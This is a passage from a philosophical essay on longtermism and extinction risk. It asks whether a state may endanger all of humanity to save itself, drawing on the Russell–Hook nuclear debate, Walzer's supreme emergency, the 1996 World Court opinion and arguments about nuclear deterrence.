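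There are no foreigners from this global point of view, so the argument can't also justify one nation in putting the others at risk. Even if all 26 trillion future people were given Mogensen's minimum weight of 1/500, extinction would be about 180 times as bad as the destruction of the United States. Partiality towards compatriots is a separate matter that depends on what governments owe their own citizens.

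### How much people would have to give up

If future people count equally and there are enough of them, even a small benefit to each could outweigh almost any sacrifice today. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under some assumptions, a generation without pure time preference would have to save at least two-thirds of its income, which he considered unacceptable.

If extinction is 78,000 times as bad as the destruction of the United States, an American government that compared only expected losses should accept the country's destruction if that cut extinction risk by more than about 0.0013 percentage points. If it gave equal weight to everyone alive today and none to future people, the cut would have to be more than about 4.2 points. Few people would accept either trade for their own country, but the first would be hard to defend even to a committed cosmopolitan.

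Parfit argued that if there is a limit to what a generation must give up, we should say so instead of pretending that later people matter less. A discount rate would reduce the weight of future deaths even when preventing them required almost no sacrifice.

In a *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Thornley distinguishes two versions of strong longtermism, one about which actions have the best consequences and the other about what people ought to do. Someone can believe that extinction would be an immense loss and still deny that anyone has a duty to give up everything to prevent it.

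In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) argue that people have a duty to act because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is small by comparison. This is plausible for a donation or a modest tax, but less so for a state that believes restraint would make it lose a war, because the sacrifice would then be enormous.

The argument may also affect only a limited number of decisions. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) explains that the usual case for longtermism focuses on a small set of risks and choices. Most decisions about schools or roads would then stay the same. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) suggests that the case may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. Governments can spread the costs among millions of taxpayers, but they are also the most likely to have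 to choose between national defeat and a danger to everyone. Even if governments should make large sacrifices, voters may not let them.

Longtermist and cosmopolitan demands can also conflict. Southan (2022), summarizing another paper by Mogensen, reports that utilitarianism seems to prioritize improving the long-term future over helping people who are very poor today. Singer's reader might therefore save the child in the pond but send no money to the refugees. Many cosmopolitans would see this as a reason to reject the claim that the absence of future lives is such a great loss.

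### If the danger never goes away

The argument assumes that preventing extinction now would give humanity a long future, but humanity might survive one disaster and soon die out in another. If the risk of extinction is always 10 percent a century, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one century, 81 percent of surviving two and 73 percent of surviving three. Adding up the chances for every future century gives an average of nine full centuries, or ten counting the century in which humanity dies out.

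In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), David Thorstad uses this kind of reasoning to challenge the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If people eliminated this century's 10 percent risk but left the later risk unchanged, average survival would rise from nine full centuries to ten. If the risk were always 1 percent, eliminating it for this century would raise the average from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one century. A higher risk leaves more to prevent now, but it also shortens the future people would save, and the two effects cancel out.

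The objection is much less damaging to the ranking of extinction and national destruction. The table assumes today's birth rate and counts everyone equally.

| Expected future | People born later | Loss from extinction compared with the destruction of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | None counted | 24 times |
| 10 centuries (10% risk a century) | About 130 billion | About 400 times |
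| 100 centuries (1% risk a century) | About 1.3 trillion | About 3,900 times |
| 2,000 centuries | About 26 trillion | About 78,000 times |

Longtermists usually answer with the *time of perils hypothesis*, which holds that extinction risk is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 10 percent in each of the next three centuries and then drops to 0.01 percent per century. Eliminating this century's risk would then add about 810 centuries to the expected future. Someone who gave this scenario only a 1 percent chance, and otherwise expected a constant risk of 10 percent per century, would still expect a gain of about nine centuries, compared with one if the risk were certain to stay at 10 percent. Nearly all of that gain would come from a scenario they considered very unlikely, and some people are reluctant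 to make large sacrifices on that basis.

The time of perils hypothesis needs an explanation of why the risk would fall. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler (2025) offer one based on rivalry between states. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and they calculate that if the risk stayed the same every century, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84 percent. They argue that a world system of governance, which could be a single world state or a close union of countries, would greatly reduce the risk if it could settle disputes and make war between great powers unlikely.

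Such a system would reduce the danger that countries create by trying to outdo each other. The Soviet biological weapons program could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Trust could also make protective technology safer. Jebari and Adler cite Carl Sagan's argument that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase extinction risk without international institutions that countries trusted.

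Thorstad had doubted that a world government would help enough. He reasoned that states have an incentive to protect only their own citizens, so a government responsible for everyone would have only about twenty times as much incentive to prevent extinction as the United States has now. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending arms races and wars, whatever the government's incentives. Their reply fits the models of technological races, in which distrust can keep both sides racing.

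Their case that a world system will emerge is weaker. They cite theorists who think that nuclear weapons, trade, democracy or the desire for recognition will push states towards unity. They also note that trade grew from about 25 percent of global output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022. But growing trade does not show that great powers will give up control of their weapons. John Mearsheimer, a realist, argues that states will not submit to institutions that mainly serve powerful countries. A world government could also become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

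Timing is also a problem. Alexander Wendt, who considers a world state inevitable, guesses that it will take about 200 years. If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at one in six per century until then, there would be a 31 percent chance of catastrophe before the world state arrived.

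## Whether a state may endanger humanity to save itself

Someone who believes that every life counts equally can still think that a government should put its own citizens first. A doctor puts her own patients first without believing that other doctors' patients matter less. Defenders of national partiality often reason in a similar way. How much partiality they permit usually depends on whether a government is helping its citizens or protecting them by endangering other people.

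### Helping compatriots and endangering foreigners

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that governments often have to treat foreigners better than their own citizens. A government may draft its citizens into the army, but not people who live abroad. It may dam a river that waters its citizens' farms, but may not cut off the water to a country downstream. Citizens have a stronger claim than foreigners to their government's help, but not a stronger claim to be left unharmed.

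Goodin explained a government's special duty to its own citizens as a division of labor. Everyone needs protection, and the world works better if each government looks after a particular group of people. On this account, a government's duty to its citizens is its share of a duty to everyone, so it cannot justify endangering everyone else.

David Miller defends more partiality than Goodin does, because he thinks national ties are valuable in themselves. But in *Reasonable Partiality towards Compatriots* (2005) he divides the duty to respect human rights into four: not violating them ourselves, securing them for the people in our care, stopping others from violating them, and stepping in when others have failed. A nation has the least freedom to favor its own people under the first duty and the most under the last, where it may pay for its own schools before foreign clinics.

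A single weight on foreign lives can't represent this view. In the example of the military leaders, suppose that losing the war would destroy the nation. By going ahead, a state the size of the United States would prevent about 300 million expected deaths at home and cause about 790 million abroad, or 2.6 foreign deaths for each compatriot saved. Someone who gives nearly all her charity to compatriots could still refuse, because she thinks killing bystanders is worse than failing to save people. For a state of 1.4 billion, the figure is about 0.55 foreign deaths for each compatriot saved. Someone who counts everyone now alive equally would favor that gamble, but she would reject it if she also thought killing a bystander was twice as bad as failing to save someone.

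A government that won't pay for another country's vaccines is declining to help, but one that plans a war whose fallout would kill people in neutral countries, or builds a technology it thinks might kill everyone, is endangering people. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since every government unavoidably imposes some risk on foreigners. Sven Ove Hansson, who studies the ethics of risk, proposed in 2003 that we may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Flying airliners over foreign towns meets this condition because the people below fly too, but imposing a 10 percent chance of killing everyone so that one country can win a war clearly does not.

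### Surrender or annihilation

During the Cold War, philosophers argued over whether the West should risk a nuclear war rather than submit to Communism. *Time* reported in February 1958 that Bertrand Russell thought nuclear disarmament would probably bring Communist domination, and that he preferred this to the prospect of nuclear war. Christianity Today (1958) quoted the report as an example of "amazing distortion". The American philosopher Sidney Hook attacked Russell's position in *The New Leader* that April. The two were still arguing in July, when Hook called his last reply "Bertrand Russell Retreats", according to BRACERS (2004), a catalog of Russell's papers.

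Russell later restated his position in *Has Man a Future?* (1961), and Hook restated his in *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a magazine symposium. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers published an answer in 1958, in a book translated as *The Future of Mankind*. None of them was mainly defending his own country. Hook wanted to protect what he called the free world, so the dispute was about whether anything could justify a risk to everyone.

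They disagreed first about the odds. Russell wrote that flights of birds, and once the moon, had set off American alarms and sent bombers on their way to Russia. He thought an accidental war unlikely in any given month but almost certain over the years people expected the Cold War to last. A reviewer in The Spectator (January 1959) took Russell's reasoning to mean odds of about three to one that a nuclear war would happen.

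Hook was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the West was ready to fight one. He argued that the Communists expected to win without a war and would start one only if sure of an easy victory. He also thought disarming would not guarantee survival, because the Soviet Union and China might turn their weapons on each other, leaving the West "both Red and Dead". Hook (1962) called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a nuclear war would end all life. Jaspers took that possibility more seriously, but hoped that people would change their way of thinking in time to escape both the bomb and totalitarian rule.

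Hook also argued that if the West says it will disarm even when the Soviet Union refuses reasonable controls, the Soviet Union has no reason to accept them. Stating a preference for surrender may therefore make surrender more likely. This is a reason for leaders to be careful about what they say, but it doesn't show which outcome is worse.

Russell was willing to assume that Communism was as bad as its worst enemies claimed, but he also listed Western crimes, including support for Franco's Spain and for Portugal's repression in Angola. Hook rightly replied that the list was beside the point, because anyone who thinks nuclear war would destroy mankind must oppose it no matter how free the West is. Hook considered the Soviet camps hardly better than the Nazi ones, and he asked why people had died fighting Hitler if their survivors would submit to a similar regime.

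Jaspers went further and wrote that all life, not just one person's, could be staked for the sake of a life worth living. But according to Worldview's *To the Summit—Reluctantly*, his former student Hannah Arendt had already observed that a man can choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race. Russell similarly argued that Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who asked for liberty or death, might have helped other Americans become free by dying, but that nobody can build a free society "upon a world of corpses".

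Hook said it would take a book to answer this kind of argument, and relied instead on his belief that there would be survivors. His case depends more on the odds of survival than his talk of courage suggests. Jaspers's case does not depend on those odds, and it is much harder to defend, because after extinction nobody would have a life worth living.

Russell and Hook also disagreed about whether tyranny can be reversed. Russell thought that past tyrannies had all eventually been reformed or removed, and that improvement remained possible as long as people existed. Hook answered that the resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or fighting him. A Communist government with the only nuclear weapons could order a city to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. Jaspers had noted in an earlier book that Germany and Italy got rid of their dictators only through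 defeat by other countries.

The extinction risk worth accepting to resist a world tyranny depends on how long the tyranny would last. As a rough calculation, suppose humanity has 200,000 years left and a tyranny would make life worthless for 200 of them. It would then destroy a thousandth of the future's value, so someone who valued every year equally should resist only if resisting added less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A 1 percent chance that the tyranny would never end raises this limit to about 1.1 points. If the tyranny were certain to last forever, any chance of escaping it would be worth taking. Few people think life under even the worst governments is worth nothing, so the real limits would be lower.

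Risking extinction to avoid tyranny seems more reasonable to someone who counts only people now alive. None of them would outlive a tyranny of 200 years, so for them it might as well be permanent.

The Cold War ended without the nuclear war that Russell had thought almost certain, and deterrence lasted, as Hook said it would. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 fits Russell's view that tyrannies pass. But the Soviet Union had strong free rivals, so its fall is weak evidence that a tyranny ruling the whole world would also pass. A few decades without a nuclear war are also consistent with quite a high risk of one.

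### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that a political community may sometimes do what an individual may not. A man under attack may fight his attacker, but he may not kill a bystander to save himself. Walzer thought a community may deliberately kill innocent people if it faces an imminent danger as terrible as Nazi rule and has no other way to avert it. He called this situation a *supreme emergency*, a term he took from Winston Churchill.

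Walzer's main case was the British bombing of German cities. He thought the bombing might have been justified early in the war, when Britain was fighting almost alone and had few other ways to strike at Germany. By the middle of 1942, before most of the bombing took place, the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting too, and that justification no longer applied.

Walzer admitted that he wasn't sure he could explain why communities have this larger right. In a later lecture, *Emergency Ethics* (1988), he suggested that a community links people now alive to their ancestors and descendants, so its destruction is a greater loss than the deaths of its present members. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that this gives states an exemption without explaining why other groups, including ones that practice terrorism, can't claim it too.

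Even if Walzer is right, his argument doesn't easily extend to acts that endanger everyone. It rests on the value of communities that continue through time, and extinction would end all of them, including the one that took the risk. Any right to take such a risk would also have to belong to every community. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations once took a 1 percent risk of human extinction to save itself, humanity would have about a 14 percent chance of surviving them all. Communities that wanted to last would have good reason to deny each other this right.

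Walzer thought nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition. He reluctantly accepted nuclear threats as a way of preventing nuclear war, because he saw no practical alternative among states that distrusted each other. But he did not think that destroying the enemy's cities could be just.

An enemy might instead threaten every community at once. Taking some risk to stop it could then be justified for everyone's sake, and an impartial person might support it, but this justification doesn't give a state the right to put its own nation first.

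### The World Court's unresolved clause

In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court gave its advisory opinion on July 8, 1996. All 14 judges agreed that no law specifically authorizes nuclear weapons, and by 11 votes to 3 they found no universal ban. They split 7 to 7 on the central question, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie.

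In the paragraph that passed in this way, the court stated that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. It added that it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake".

The judges were less evenly divided over nuclear weapons than the vote suggests. Three of the seven who voted against the paragraph did so because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every case, so ten of the 14 judges considered them at least generally unlawful. Another dissenter, Rosalyn Higgins, criticized the court for failing to answer the question.

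Bedjaoui said in a declaration attached to the opinion that leaving a question open is different from granting permission. He warned that a state using nuclear weapons to save itself might endanger all mankind, and called it foolhardy to put the state's survival first without hesitation. Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer was more sympathetic to the state, arguing that if nuclear weapons were an attacked state's last resort, forbidding them could amount to denying it the right to defend itself.

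Whether such a use would endanger humanity depends on what the state does. Some governments told the court that small nuclear weapons could be used against warships or troops in thinly populated areas. A country could do this without killing many outsiders, unless the strike led to a larger war. The judges agreed unanimously that any use would have to comply with the law of armed conflict, and the court noted that the law of neutrality applies to all weapons. So the unresolved clause might cover a single strike at sea, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a state may fight a war that kills hundreds of millions of neutrals. The opinion is not binding, and the nuclear powers kept their weapons.

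### Who gains from deterrence

Threatening a nuclear war is different from fighting one, especially if the threat makes war less likely. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that it could be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Retaliating after a nuclear attack would be wrong, he reasoned, because it would kill innocent people and save nobody, but a sincere intention to retaliate might prevent the attack.

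Kavka also proposed that when nobody can estimate the probabilities of disasters but people can tell which is more likely, they should choose the policy that makes disaster least likely. He thought that Soviet domination or attack was more likely if the United States disarmed than nuclear war was if it kept its weapons, so the rule favored keeping them. Douglas Lackey disagreed. Sterba explains that Lackey endorsed unilateral nuclear disarmament partly because he had compared the expected consequences of the alternatives. A less likely disaster can still have worse expected consequences if it kills far more people.

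Kavka's rule is sensible only when the disasters are about equally bad. McMahan's essay on deterrence and future generations shows why they may not be. If the loss of all later generations counts against extinction, a nuclear war that might cause it is a far worse prospect than foreign rule, and Americans could not choose between them by asking which they would rather face themselves.

Rendall (2007) makes the most direct challenge in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*. Rendall accepts for the sake of argument the claim of the bomb's defenders that it makes war rare, which gives present people "a better chance of dying in bed". But even a small yearly risk adds up, so deterrence will eventually fail, and every generation after the war will suffer the consequences of a policy that protected those before it.

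The political scientist Joseph Nye hoped to avoid this conclusion by steadily reducing the risk. An annual risk that started at 1 percent and fell by a fifth every year would add up to less than 5 percent over all time. But Rendall considers such a rapid decline optimistic even for someone who believes relations between states can improve. Realists, who expect rivalry to last, have no reason to expect any steady decline.

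Rendall tests deterrence against three theories of justice:

- *Social contract.* People who did not know whether they would be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700 would not agree to rely on thousands of nuclear weapons.
- *Fair shares.* Later generations are entitled to a planet as livable as the one we inherited.
- *Utilitarianism.* Centuries of suffering after a war would outweigh the earlier benefits.

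Nye objected that later generations might want liberty as well as life. Rendall replies by asking whether the Crusaders would have had the right to risk a nuclear holocaust to keep Jerusalem Christian. Most people today would say no, and people in the year 3000 may find our causes just as strange. The comparison is less persuasive if people will always value freedom from tyranny, which Hook thought was at stake.

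Rendall's argument works best for a global catastrophe with survivors. If a war killed everyone, no later generation would suffer from it, so it would be hard to claim that we had exploited later generations. Rendall thinks a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even then, the non-identity problem arises, since people born after the war would not have existed without the policies that led to it. Rendall answers mainly that such reasoning would also excuse wasting the world's resources, which few people accept. He adds that survivors with wretched lives could still complain of having been born into them.

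His practical conclusions are milder than his language. He thinks countries without the bomb should not acquire it, and that Britain and France should consider disarmament. He thinks the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals to around 200 warheads each. He does not recommend that they give up all their weapons, because they could rearm during a conflict, and a failed attempt at disarmament might make a catastrophic war more likely.

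### Does deterrence lower the total risk?

Defenders of deterrence can reply that it also protects foreigners and future people. An invented example shows what this claim requires. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, each year would carry a 2 percent chance of a world war that killed 3 percent of humanity, about the share that died in the Second World War. Suppose also that deterrence prevents all such wars but brings a 0.2 percent yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills a quarter of humanity.

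| What one counts | Expected loss per year with deterrence | Without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, no risk of extinction | 4.1 million lives | 4.9 million lives |
| The same, with a 1% chance that a nuclear war causes extinction, and 100 billion future people | 6.2 million lives | 4.9 million lives |

Deterrence is slightly better in the first row and worse in the second. But the last column leaves out the possibility that someone would rebuild nuclear weapons during a world war. If more than about one such war in 44 turned nuclear and was as destructive as the other nuclear wars in the example, deterrence would be better in the second row too. Nobody knows any of these numbers, and small changes to them reverse the result.

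Rendall replies that rebuilt or reduced arsenals would do less damage. He would choose an earlier war with limited damage over a later one with unlimited damage because the generation that relied on the weapons would suffer more of the harm, though that generation is unlikely to share his preference.

If the defense succeeds, it shows that the nuclear powers are making humanity safer on balance, but not that they would be entitled to endanger humanity for their own sake. A government that relies on this defense should want to know whether the claim is true, and should give up any weapons that add to the total risk, even if they make its own citizens safer.

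### What citizens can authorize

The diplomat George Kennan gave a well-known reason for governments to disregard outsiders' interests. In *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985), he wrote that a government is "an agent, not a principal", whose primary duty is to the interests of the society it represents. On this view, officials who sacrificed those interests to help humanity would be like trustees giving away somebody else's money.

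Kennan accepted limits on what a government may do for its citizens. *On Absolute Morality* reports his view that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction goes far beyond the limits of a just war. This is consistent with a government being its citizens' agent, because an agent has no more rights than the people who appointed it. A lawyer should favor her client, but she may not threaten the jury, even if the client tells her to. If individual citizens may not kill bystanders to save themselves, they can't give their government permission to do it for them. Anyone who thinks they can must explain, as Walzer tried to, where the community's extra right comes from.

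Russell put the same objection on behalf of the neutral countries. He asked how disliking Communism could give the West a right to kill people in India and Africa who wanted only to be left alone, and whether democracy didn't require their consent. His question is awkward for anyone who defends nuclear war in the name of self-government, because a president can learn from an American election what Americans will accept, but not what Indians will.

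Kennan's view also assumes that citizens' interests stop at the border. Surveys suggest that many citizens give foreigners substantial weight, at least when sharing money, so an official who ignores foreigners may be misrepresenting the people who elected him. But this defense of outsiders depends on voters continuing to care about them, while the limit on what citizens can authorize would hold even if they stopped.

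Like outsiders, a state's future citizens never gave it a mandate. Rendall points out that when analysts say disarmament would make the United States less secure, they don't specify which Americans they mean. Disarmament might endanger those alive today and protect those born in 300 years. A government that claims to act for the nation through time can't dismiss these future Americans as foreigners, and they have not agreed to be put at risk to protect people alive today.

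Some critics thought that nuclear weapons made it impossible for a state to carry out its duty, as its citizens' agent, to protect them. *Reclaiming nuclear politics?* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2014), a study of Russell and three other writers of the 1950s, describes their shared conviction that national frameworks were no longer adequate. If a state cannot protect its citizens by threatening everyone, even a government loyal only to them should look for another way to protect them. This argument overstates the case if deterrence does prevent wars, but it is a fair objection to any gamble in which the citizens would die along with everyone else.

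The duty to outsiders has limits too. A government may refuse to let its country be destroyed for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, even if an impartial calculation favors the sacrifice. Refusing that sacrifice is different from creating the danger. The hardest cases arise when a state has already built a dangerous weapon and giving it up would expose its citizens to a rival that kept its own. The state's government might reasonably ask for time and for proof that the rival is disarming. It would have much less excuse for adding new dangers in the meantime or rejecting an agreement it could verify.

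A country's consent can also change what it may reasonably complain about. Under the American war plan of 1961, fallout might have killed people in neutral Finland and Austria. Finland joined NATO in 2023, accepting the alliance's nuclear protection along with its risks, while Austria has stayed out and helped lead the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons.
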